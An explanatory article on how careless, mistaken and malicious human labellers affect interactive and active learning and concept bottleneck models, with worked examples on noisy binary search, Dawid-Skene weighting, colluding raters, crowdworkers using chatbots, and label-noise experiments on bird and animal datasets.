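# Can human feedback in interactive learning be trusted? Careless labellers, malicious concept labels and the defences

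## Interactive learning and the assumption that people answer correctly

In interactive learning, a machine learning model and a person exchange queries, answers and corrections over many rounds of training. In ordinary supervised training, developers first collect a finished set of labelled examples, such as photographs of birds labelled by species, and then train a model on it without further involvement from the people who wrote the labels. In an interactive system, those people also label new examples during training, correct mistakes and, in some designs, correct the reasons behind a prediction. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the idea to query learning, a line of theory from the 1980s in which an algorithm identifies an unknown concept by querying an "oracle".

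In interactive learning, the labeller is called an oracle, whether they are a paid online worker, a radiologist or an ordinary user of an app. The oracle assumption is that the labeller's answer is always correct and should override the model. Real labellers make mistakes, and a few of them lie, so the usefulness of an interactive system depends partly on how it behaves when the assumption fails.

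### The query, the answer and the update

Active learning, the best-known kind of interactive learning, aims to save labour by having the model choose which examples a person should label. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that transcribing speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long.

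The usual procedure starts with a small labelled set, L, and a large pool of unlabelled examples, U. Suppose the task is to name the species in a photograph. A program trains a model on L, then uses it to assign each photograph in U a probability for every species. A common selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the photograph on which the model is least certain. A picture that gets 0.51 for one sparrow species and 0.49 for another goes to the labeller before a picture that gets 0.99 for a pelican. The program adds the photograph and the labeller's answer to L, retrains the model, and repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

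Settles illustrates the gain with 400 artificial points from two overlapping classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling reached 90%. On a more realistic task, distinguishing baseball from hockey newsgroup posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random choice and 81% with uncertainty sampling. In both demonstrations, the labels came with the data rather than from a person who might answer incorrectly.

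Users can also look for errors themselves and correct what they find. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) distinguish this approach from systems in which the machine picks the examples. Correcting a bird classifier this way is easier if the user has access to the intermediate predictions behind the final label, as in concept bottleneck models.

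### Birds, concepts and interventions

Much of the research on such models uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to filter and annotate them. Each photograph is labelled with its species and 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups such as wing colour or beak shape. The group for belly colour alone has 15 options. Wah and colleagues warned in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that attributes are open to more error and subjectivity than species names.

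Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each attribute annotation came from a single worker with no birding expertise, and some workers saw a red belly where others saw a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Koh and colleagues cleaned the data by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wings", every crow gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species, and later work commonly uses the same set. The vote pools different photographs of a species rather than several opinions on one photograph, so it also removes real differences between males and females or between young and old birds.

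A concept label is a person's statement that a human-readable property, such as "black beak", is present in an example or absent from it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses these properties as an intermediate step. A concept predictor *g* takes the photograph *x* and outputs a list of concept values, ĉ = *g*(*x*). A class predictor *f* takes only those values and outputs the species:

ŷ = *f*(ĉ) = *f*(*g*(*x*))

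The concepts are the only input to *f*. In the simplest training scheme, which Koh and colleagues call the independent bottleneck, *g* learns to predict the human concept labels from photographs, while *f* learns separately to predict the species from the same labels. A wrong concept label therefore enters the training data of both *g* and *f*.

Once the model is in use, a person can replace a predicted concept value with their own and run *f* again, which is called an intervention. In an invented example with two species, the concepts are *b* for "black beak" and *r* for "reddish-brown wings". The black-billed cuckoo scores 3*b*, the yellow-billed cuckoo scores 1 + *r*, and the model predicts the species with the higher score. A badly lit photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo, but *g* outputs *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1. The scores are 0.6 and 1.1, so the model predicts the wrong species. If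 a user who can see the beak sets *b* to 1, the scores become 3 and 1.1, and the prediction is correct.

A user's correction can also introduce an error. With better light, *g* outputs *b* = 0.9, the scores are 2.7 and 1.1, and the model is right without help. If a hasty user then sets *b* to 0, the scores become 0 and 1.1 and the prediction is wrong. *f* does not compare the user's value with the photograph. On CUB one mistake can do more damage, because Koh and colleagues let a single answer about, say, wing colour set all the wing-colour concepts at once. A wrong colour then normally switches the true concept off and a false one on.

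Even correct answers can fail to help if the model's concepts no longer match the human ones. Koh and colleagues trained one model with *f* and *g* together and gave concept accuracy very little weight. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased its error.

### Where the oracle comes in

Koh and colleagues simulated their interventions with a user who looks up the true value of any concept in the dataset, rather than recruiting people. Their second task was to grade knee arthritis from x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They called the bird results "still optimistic" because real experts make mistakes in identifying concepts. Even the "true" values in the x-ray data came mostly from one radiologist's reading rather than from a consensus of several.

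Four years later, in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) listed the assumption as a limitation of their own method, CB2M, which stores past interventions and reapplies them to similar images. They described it as common in work on CBMs (citing Koh and colleagues) and, more generally, in active learning (citing Settles) and interactive learning. They also warned that a malicious user who knows the right answer may give a wrong one.

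Settles's survey assumes that people answer correctly, without arguing for it. In the cycle it describes, the program adds the new example to L and carries on as in ordinary supervised learning, without anyone checking the answer. Most of the theory the survey covers also assumes noise-free data, although Settles points to work from 2006 onwards on "agnostic" active learning, which drops that condition. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption most bluntly, saying that systems of this kind typically treat the human as an oracle "whose predictions should always override those of the model".

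The assumption that people answer correctly persists. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, still describe infallible labellers as the conventional set-up. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, name five main limitations of models trained on human concept labels. One is unpredictable interventions, which they attribute to how the model was trained and which concepts the person picks; they do not list honest mistakes by that person. Even methods designed for wrong labels can partly rely on the assumption. The survey *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) criticises one that filters out suspicious labels using a model trained on a small, supposedly clean starting batch. The labellers in that work err up to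 60% of the time, and its inventors do not explain how anyone verified the batch.

Researchers have decent reasons for assuming correct answers. A simulated labeller costs almost nothing, because the experimenter hides the labels of an existing dataset and reveals them on request. It also isolates the effect of the algorithm. If two selection rules both get perfect answers, any difference in accuracy comes from the rules and not from labelling errors. Designers of systems with real users have another reason, since Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles of good design, because people who see their corrections ignored may stop giving them.

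Experiments that assume perfect answers measure an upper bound on performance, and methods may rank differently when people supply the labels. For example, a rule that selects the hardest bird photographs looks best when the labeller can name every bird. Adding simulated mistakes helps only to the extent that they resemble human errors. Totakura and colleagues doubt that machine learning models capture how people annotate, so they tested eight common active learning methods on labels from real crowdworkers. Other experiments combine human data and simulation. In one test in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), real crowd behaviour shaped the error model, but a program generated most of the labels that the learner requested.

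### Kinds of wrong feedback

People give wrong answers for different reasons, and the reason determines what might help. A careless labeller could see the right answer but clicks on the wrong one. A mistaken labeller sincerely believes the wrong answer, like the worker who thinks rufous is red. An unsure labeller does not know and guesses because the form requires an answer. A malicious labeller knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one. *SoQal* (2020), a study of active learning on heart signals, lists poor training, fatigue and difficult cases as reasons why a physician might label wrongly. *A New Vision of Collaborative Active Learning* (2015) adds careless slips and suggests that pay may affect quality. Asking again may correct a careless answer, but it does little against a determined liar or a sincere error, which the same person will probably repeat. An unsure labeller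 needs a way to express doubt. Collins and colleagues note that CUB's annotators could mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".

A developer can rarely tell the cause of an error from a single label, but can sometimes see a pattern across many. Random errors are equally likely on every example, while systematic errors cluster on particular examples or classes. The difference matters for the majority vote on CUB, where most species have about 60 photographs. If workers independently mislabel the belly in one photograph out of five, the vote for the species will almost certainly be right. If most workers call rufous "red", the vote will be wrong, and the error will be applied to every photograph of the species. Targeted errors are introduced deliberately to produce a chosen result, such as making a model confuse two particular species.

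Terms in the literature are less consistent. *Variational Adversarial Active Learning* (2019) simulates a labeller who confuses visually similar classes and calls this "targeted noise", although the errors are systematic, not malicious. *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023) lists several earlier models of an imperfect labeller, including one who errs with a fixed probability, one who errs where the learning model's confidence is low, and one who may decline to answer. Wondimu and colleagues describe a harsher model, in which each piece of feedback is correct with a probability above one half and otherwise as damaging as an adversary could make it.

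The pattern of labelling errors does not reliably show their cause. A careless worker who always ticks the first option produces systematic errors, while a vandal may click at random. Label noise means wrong labels that nobody gave to achieve a particular effect, whatever their distribution. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or feedback to change what a model learns.

How far an error spreads depends on when it is made. A wrong label given during training changes the model and can affect every later prediction, whereas a wrong intervention on a standard CBM spoils only one. In systems that store interventions, a wrong one can also affect later predictions. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could fill CB2M's memory with wrong corrections, though they add that people can inspect the memory and find them. Wondimu and colleagues are more hopeful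 about human involvement. They present having a user validate inputs and intermediate results as a protection against attacks during training and use, which assumes that the user is not the attacker.

### Why interaction can magnify an error

Active learning saves labour by leaving out redundant labels, but those labels would have exposed mistakes. Settles illustrates the saving with a toy problem in which points lie on a line and the learner has to find an unknown boundary, with class 0 to its left and class 1 to its right. With random examples, the number of labels needed for an error rate ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. An active learner can ask about the middle point, discard half the line and repeat, so the number grows only with log(1/ε), which means about ten questions for 1,024 points.

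If the true boundary lies after point 256 and the labeller wrongly puts point 512, the first one queried, in class 0, the search moves to the right half and never returns. Even if every later answer is correct, the learner settles on a boundary just after point 512 and misclassifies a quarter of the points. If someone had labelled all 1,024 points and made the same single mistake, the best-fitting boundary would still be after point 256, with only point 512 on the wrong side. Practical active learners are less sensitive to errors than this search because they fit all the labels they have instead of discarding half the data after each answer. But one wrong label in 30 still affects the model far more than one in several thousand, and that model also selects the next queries.

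The queries also focus on examples that people are likely to mislabel. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* notes that the examples on which a model is most uncertain typically have noisier labels. For example, according to Wah and colleagues, many sparrow species look so alike that even expert birdwatchers struggle to tell them apart. A model trained on photographs will tend to be unsure about the same sparrows, so uncertainty sampling sends the labeller a disproportionate share of them.

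Often only one person answers. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* tries to send each example to a suitable labeller but collects only one label for it, and acknowledges that a mistake then enters the training set with no other label to offset it. For CUB, five workers marked the position of each body part in a photograph, and Wah and colleagues took the median. But Koh and colleagues report that only one worker judged whether the belly was red or rufous.

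## Repeating a question and pooling several labellers

The oldest defence against wrong answers is redundancy. A developer can ask one person the same question several times, or ask several people and combine their answers. The extra answers help to the extent that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer does not make another more likely.

### Searching for a boundary with an unreliable labeller

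The boundary search from the previous section needs ten correct answers to find one of 1,024 positions. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the search succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The program can ask each question three times and follow the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The whole search then succeeds with probability 0.972¹⁰, about 75%, and takes 30 questions. Skipping the third question whenever the first two answers agree lowers the average to about 22 without changing the majority answer. For 99% success, the program has to allow nine answers per question. That means up to 90 questions, or about 55 on average if it moves on as soon as five answers agree.

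Information theory sets a limit on how far a cleverer method could cut this. An answer that is always right carries one bit. An answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries only 1 − H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.1 that is 0.531 bits. Finding one of 1,024 positions takes ten bits, so the search needs about 10 / 0.531, or 19, questions. Making the result reliable takes more questions. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound that includes the permitted probability of failure. With 1% failure the bound is about 24 questions on average, although the formula is exact only for very large searches.

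Noisy binary search gets closer to the limit because it never rules a position out. The program starts by giving all 1,024 positions equal weight. It asks about the point that splits the total weight in half, then multiplies the weights on the side the answer favours by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2. These multipliers are twice the probabilities of a right answer (0.9) and a wrong one (0.1). The program keeps asking and reweighting until one position holds nearly all the weight. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) connects the idea to Horstein's work on sending a number over an unreliable line when the sender can see what the receiver got.

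In the earlier example, the boundary lies just after point 256, and the labeller's first answer wrongly places it to the right of point 512. With reweighting, the left half keeps 10% of the weight. The next three questions are about points near 740, 613 and 543, and the labeller correctly answers "further left" each time. The left half's share rises to 18%, 32% and then 58%, so the fifth question lands near point 439, back in the half that contains the boundary. The mistake delays the search by a few questions instead of making it fail.

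Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a formula that Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974 for the average number of questions, with *n* positions and a failure probability of δ:

(log₂ *n* + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)) / (1 − H(*p*))

Reweighting saves questions when the search has to be reliable. For 1,024 positions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 37 questions, against about 55 for repetition. If the developer accepts a 25% chance of failure, the formula guarantees only that the search will finish within 29 questions, which is worse than asking each question two or three times.

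Such searches have proved hard to analyse. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, point out two flaws in a well-known proof from 2008. The more serious one concerns independence. The labeller's errors are independent coin flips, but earlier answers determine which points the program asks about later. As a result, the answers to all questions beyond a certain point don't behave like a fixed number of independent flips. Dereniowski and colleagues give a corrected method that needs log₂ *n* / (1 − H(*p*)) questions, plus smaller terms.

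A fixed error rate is also unrealistic, because people make more mistakes close to the boundary. Gretta and Price let the error rate vary, rising towards one half near the boundary. Finding the exact position would then take too many questions, so the program only has to find a point where the answers are close to evenly split. Karp and Kleinberg showed in 2007 that this takes fewer questions than repetition when *n* is large enough. Gretta and Price estimate, though, that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms beats plain repetition only when *n* exceeds about 10 to the power 10¹¹. In simulations, Gretta and Price's own algorithm did better from about a thousand positions upwards, and at a billion positions it used 2.3 times fewer questions.

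A simpler alternative is to let the two halves overlap, so that a wrong answer about a point near the boundary does not necessarily rule out the true position. In *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*, Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues (2025) make the overlap's width adjustable. A wider overlap tolerates more errors but removes fewer candidates at each step, so the search takes longer.

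### Correcting a proposed model

Many interactive systems show the user a result, such as a ranking of search hits, and wait for a correction instead of asking questions. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) extends reweighting to this case. In each round the algorithm proposes a complete model, and the user either accepts it or points out one mistake. The feedback is correct with probability *p*, which must be above one half, and is otherwise arbitrary.

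The framework represents every possible model as a node in a graph and every permitted correction as an edge. Correct feedback must always lie on a shortest path from the proposed model to the true one. For example, if the models are rankings and the user can say that two neighbouring items are in the wrong order, each ranking is a node, and an edge joins two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, so every correct swap brings the proposal one step closer to the truth.

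Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's algorithm learns more from each such correction than it would by only swapping the two items, a method that can take 45 rounds with ten items. When the user says that item A belongs before item B, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every ranking that puts A before B by *p*, and the weight of every other ranking by 1 − *p*. It then proposes a ranking near the middle of the remaining weight, so that any correction would be inconsistent with at least half of that weight. This ranking may be quite different from the last one.

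Ten items have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 21.8. With perfect feedback, the algorithm therefore needs at most 21 corrections. With feedback that is right 90% of the time, the main term of the bound is 21.8 / 0.531, or about 41. The other terms matter less as the number of models grows. The same argument applies to classifiers and clusterings.

The framework does not apply when the user can suggest swapping any two items, however far apart, because no graph then satisfies its condition. There are also far too many rankings to keep a weight for each one. With perfect feedback, the algorithm can sample rankings efficiently instead. But Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that even approximate sampling can be intractable when some feedback is wrong.

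The final step is the least practical with real people. Reweighting leaves a short list of candidate models, and the algorithm checks each by proposing it repeatedly. With two candidates, *p* = 0.9 and an overall failure probability of 5%, the formula requires about 17 proposals of the same model. A user who wrongly accepts a ranking the first time will probably accept it every time.

### When a person repeats the same mistake

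An error is persistent if asking the same question again produces the same wrong answer. A worker who thinks rufous is red, for example, makes persistent errors. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) distinguishes persistent error from measurement error, where each reading has its own error.

Repeating a question does not help if the labeller always gives the same answer about the same point. If the labeller in the boundary search is wrong about one point in ten in this way, asking each question three times takes 30 questions and the success rate stays at 35%. Reweighting makes the result worse if it treats the repeats as independent evidence. One wrong answer favours the wrong side by 9 to 1, and three copies favour it by 729 to 1.

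Asking about different examples can help when a labeller's mistakes are scattered. A labeller who is wrong only about point 512 will be right about points 505 and 520, and those two answers place the boundary almost as well. This fails when the mistakes cluster, as they do if someone consistently confuses two species of sparrow, because the learner then finds the labeller's boundary instead of the true one.

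*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) observes that when questions can be repeated and the errors are independent, the noisy problem effectively reduces to the noise-free one. In many applications, repeating a question is impossible or gives the same result, and the theory for those cases is much less developed. The first algorithms with guarantees for persistent errors, which repetition cannot remove, date from 2010.

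Agnostic active learning makes no assumptions about the pattern of errors. Let η be the lowest error rate that any classifier of the chosen type can reach on the labels people give, and let ε be the extra error the developer will tolerate. Learning from randomly chosen examples takes a number of labels proportional to η/ε². Choosing the examples carefully can reduce this to η²/ε², but no further. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and the complexity of the classifier, these come to 1,000 and 100 labels. Halving ε quadruples both. With perfect answers, the boundary search needs only log₂(1/ε) labels, or about 7 when ε = 0.01.

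*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that active learning always keeps some advantage under arbitrary noise, which had been an open question for two decades. The leading term is always smaller than in passive learning, by a factor proportional to η. In this example, the saving shrinks from exponential to a constant factor of about ten. "Error" in this theory means disagreement with the labels people would give, so if every labeller calls a rufous belly red, a classifier that does the same makes no error.

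The prospects improve under milder assumptions. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) studies a condition that limits how many examples can have labels close to a coin flip, and finds that active learning then beats random selection for nearly all noise levels. According to *Interactive Machine Learning: From Theory to Scale* (Zhu, 2023), most guarantees for active learning rely on low noise. A learner that asks about the examples it is least sure of can use up its queries on ones whose labels are nearly random, where more answers teach it little. Zhu's algorithm regains the exponential saving in labels without a low-noise condition by producing a classifier that can decline to predict on such examples. Each abstention is counted as slightly less error than a random guess.

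*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that when an adversary corrupts only labels, finding the best-fitting classifier takes no more data than it does under random errors. The result assumes that the adversary controls a random share of the labels and that some classifier fits the clean data perfectly. It applies to learning from a finished dataset. The chapter does not cover active learning, and it treats poisoning separately from noise.

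Experiments suggest that modest error rates do limited damage. In *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (2020), wrong labels reduced the advantage of active learning over random selection but did not remove it. *Active Clustering with Model-Based Uncertainty Reduction* (2014) cites tests on Mechanical Turk in which people erred on 1.2% of questions about faces and 1.9% of questions about leaves. With a simulated error rate of 2%, its method for grouping images improved more slowly but still clearly outperformed the alternatives, while asking randomly chosen questions made the grouping worse overall. The simulated errors were random, so the test provides little evidence about people who are consistently wrong.

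### Asking several people

Different people are less likely to make the same mistake than one person is to repeat it. Suppose three labellers each err 20% of the time, independently. Their majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, about half the individual rate. With five such labellers, the probability falls to 5.8%. The same arithmetic applies to voting among classifiers, a defence against malicious concept labels.

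If one of the three labellers always gives the wrong answer, the majority vote is right only when both honest labellers are, which happens 64% of the time. The 36% error rate is worse than that of a single honest labeller. Two liars who agree in advance decide every vote. They could also vote honestly on most examples and lie only on the few they care about, so their overall record would look good. Two honest labellers who share a misconception can also outvote the third, without planning to.

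### Estimating each labeller's reliability

A majority vote counts a careful labeller and a careless one equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, 1979) describes a way to weight people by their reliability without knowing any of the true answers. Dawid and Skene intended it for cases where clinicians record different things about the same patient. Developers now use the method, known as Dawid-Skene, to combine answers from online workers.

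The true answers and the labellers' scores are each easy to work out once the other is known. The algorithm therefore starts from a rough guess at the answers, uses it to score the labellers, uses the scores to re-estimate the answers, and repeats. In the invented example below, five labellers say whether the bird in each of eight photographs has a black beak. The last three columns give the estimated probability that it does.

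| Photo | A | B | C | D | E | Share of "yes" votes | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
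| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The algorithm's first guess for each photograph is its share of "yes" votes. The shares in that column add up to four across eight photographs, so the starting probability of a black beak is 0.5.

Next the method scores the labellers. A said "yes" on photographs 1 to 4, whose shares add up to 2.8, so A found 2.8 of an estimated four black beaks, or 70%. The same calculation for beaks that are not black also gives 70%, because the table is symmetrical. B has the same score, while C, D and E get 60%. Each labeller has a separate rate for each true answer, so the method can detect someone who says "yes" too readily.

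The algorithm then uses these scores to revise the answers. On photograph 4, A and B said "yes" and the other three said "no". If the beak is black, A and B are right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.7² × 0.4³ = 0.0314. If it is not black, the reverse is true, which has probability 0.3² × 0.6³ = 0.0194. The two starting probabilities are equal and cancel out, so the chance of a black beak is 0.0314 / (0.0314 + 0.0194) = 0.62, which favours "yes" even though most of the labellers said "no".

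The second round scores everyone again with the new probabilities. A and B rise to 82%, while C, D and E fall to 57%. The estimate for photograph 4 rises to 0.90. Further rounds push A and B towards 100% and the others towards 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

The calculation assumes that the labellers err independently given the true answer. The result is sensible if A and B are careful people who looked at the photographs separately. But the table would look the same if B had copied every answer from A, or if both had agreed on what to say. The algorithm would still raise them to 100% and treat the three independent labellers as noise. Eight photographs are also far too few to justify near-certainty about anyone.

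### Test questions and disagreement

A developer can check labellers by mixing in questions whose answers are already known. Suppose a worker must get at least 8 of 10 yes-or-no test questions right. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, but an honest worker with a 20% error rate passes only 68% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, the guesser still passes about 6% of the time and the honest worker 91%. A fair test therefore needs quite a few questions, and someone reliable has to answer them all first.

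Test questions catch careless labellers better than malicious ones, who can pass the test and lie afterwards, or lie only about chosen examples. Filtering chatbot users by their record has the same weakness. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, say that questions with known answers make little sense for open-ended tasks such as translating a paragraph, where many answers are equally good. They also expect the method to work poorly when students grade each other's work and agree to inflate the marks.

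Disagreement between labellers may show which examples are hard. Vembu and Zilles (2016), in *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels*, measure it by counting the pairs of labellers who disagree about an example. With ten labellers, a 9-1 split gives 9 such pairs and a 5-5 split gives 25. Their method builds on an earlier one, similar to Dawid-Skene, that also trains a classifier and scores each labeller by how closely their answers match its predictions. Vembu and Zilles give examples with more disagreement less influence on both the classifier and the scores.

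Vembu and Zilles tested this with 12 simulated labellers. One was always right, one was always wrong, and ten made more mistakes near the boundary between the classes. The best setting beat the earlier method on 88 of 100 artificial datasets with heavy noise. With light noise it made no significant difference. Ignoring contested examples too strictly removed most of the benefit. The simulation favours the method because the labellers were designed to disagree more on hard examples. Vembu and Zilles say it is an open question whether real labellers behave this way.

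Their approach also conflicts with uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples near the boundary that this method gives less weight. A developer who uses both would pay for labels and then largely ignore them. Disagreement can also come from careless labelling. The labellers split three to two on photograph 4 in the table, which could be because the picture is dark or because three of them were careless.

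### When most of the crowd may be dishonest

Steinhardt and colleagues ask what a manager can still learn if honest people are a minority. In their model, *n* raters score the quality of *n* items from 0 to 1. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, but the manager does not know which ones. The rest can do anything, including working together with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items and can rate a small number personally.

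To count as reliable, raters must make their errors independently and roughly agree with the manager about which items are better, though some can be harsher than others. In the simplest case, a rater who matches the manager's yes-or-no judgement only three times in five still counts as reliable.

The task is impossible without the manager's own ratings when α is below one half. Dishonest raters could copy the honest group's behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, praising bad ones as consistently as the honest group praises good ones. Nobody could then tell from the ratings alone which group was honest.

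The manager can use a few trusted ratings to identify the reliable raters. Reliable raters agree with each other, so they form a large group with similar opinions. If they make up a quarter of the crowd, there can be at most four separate groups of that size, and the manager can choose the one that best fits the trusted ratings. In practice, two raters rarely judge the same items, so the algorithm cannot compare them directly. It fills in the missing judgements by looking for a table of preferences that has few distinct patterns and still fits the ratings. It also makes every rater choose the same number of top items, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving high marks to half the items.

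With 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below that of the true best items. Up to a constant factor, each rater has to judge 1/(βα³ε⁴) items, and the manager has to judge log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number depends on the size of the crowd, so a manager with a million items needs no more trusted ratings than one with ten thousand.

The method still needs many judgements. If half the raters are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items, and ε is 0.2, the formulas give 10,000 judgements per rater and about 150 for the manager, ignoring constant factors. If only a quarter of the raters are reliable, each has to judge eight times as many. The manager's share is already close to the minimum, but Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' share could probably be reduced. They leave open whether active learning, which chooses questions based on earlier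 answers, would help.

The guarantee also applies to the average quality of the chosen set, so a few bad items can get through. That may be acceptable for a large dataset, but an attacker who needs only a handful of wrong labels could stay within the permitted error.

### Workers who answer with language models

Every method for pooling labellers needs at least some people whose errors are independent, which is harder to count on when workers can paste a question into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% of workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody told them not to. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people from a popular platform for research participants, and 34% said they had used a language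 model to help answer open-ended questions.

The Veselovsky team collected its data in 2023, when chatbots were less capable and less widely used, so 30% may be too low for such tasks today. Both studies concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. A worker who only has to tick a box for belly colour gains less from using one, so the figures do not apply directly to that kind of labelling.

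When two of three labellers use the same model and it gives them the same answer, that answer wins the vote. The effect is the same as with the two colluders, even though neither labeller knows about the other. Suppose the model errs 20% of the time, as the workers do, and each worker uses it with probability 0.3. At least two of the three then use it on 21.6% of the questions, and the majority vote's error rate rises from 10.4% to 12.5%. If everyone uses it, the error rate is 20%, and hiring more people does not lower it. Having labellers use different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

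Labels can become more accurate when workers copy them from a model. If three workers all copied from a model that errs 5% of the time, their vote would still be more accurate than that of three people who answer for themselves and each err 20% of the time. But the remaining errors would be systematic, and comparing the workers' answers would no longer reveal them. Dawid-Skene would tend to make this worse, because it estimates reliability from agreement, and workers who share a model agree unusually often, like A and B in the table.

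Test questions don't reliably expose such workers either, since a good model answers them correctly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the survey equivalent of test questions. This shows that a determined person could cheat this way, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

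In the summarising task, asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut estimated use by about half. Summaries from workers who had been asked not to use one also contained fewer of the essential keywords.

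## Careless concept labels in training data for bird recognition

Only one worker labelled the attributes of each CUB photograph, so developers cannot combine several opinions. A careless label can cause errors in both parts of a concept bottleneck model, the concept predictor *g* and the class predictor *f*.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of such errors by deliberately adding them to CUB and AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes.

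### Flipping labels at random

Park and colleagues flipped each concept label in the training data from "present" to "absent", or the reverse, independently and with a fixed probability. They trained *g* and *f* separately on the corrupted labels. Each bird photograph has 112 concept labels, so flipping 10% of them gives the average photograph about 11 wrong labels and leaves almost no photographs with every label correct.

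| Labels flipped | Wrong labels per bird photo | Concept accuracy (CUB) | Species accuracy (CUB) | Species accuracy with every concept corrected (CUB) | Animal accuracy (AwA2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 11 | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 22 | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 34 | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 45 | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

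At 40% noise, the model identifies the correct species 4% of the time, although it still predicts 85% of the concepts correctly. Random guessing among 200 species would be correct 0.5% of the time.

Wrong species names did far less harm than wrong concept labels. When Park and colleagues corrupted only the concept labels, accuracy fell almost as far as when they also corrupted the species labels. They attribute this to the simplicity of *f*, a single linear layer that has little capacity to memorise wrong species names.

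At 30% noise, accuracy fell by only 9.4 points on AwA2, compared with 51 on CUB. This is probably because AwA2 has about 750 photographs per class, while CUB has about 60, so random errors average out more. It probably also helps that 50 kinds of animal are easier to tell apart than 200 kinds of bird. But between 30% and 40% noise, accuracy on AwA2 fell by another 35 points.

### Why 85% of concepts is not enough

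The 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour, and a species usually has about one value from each group, so a typical bird has at most about 28 of the 112 properties. A program that always answered "absent" would therefore score at least about 75%. The clean model's 96.5% is about 21 points above that baseline, and 40% noise removes half of that lead.

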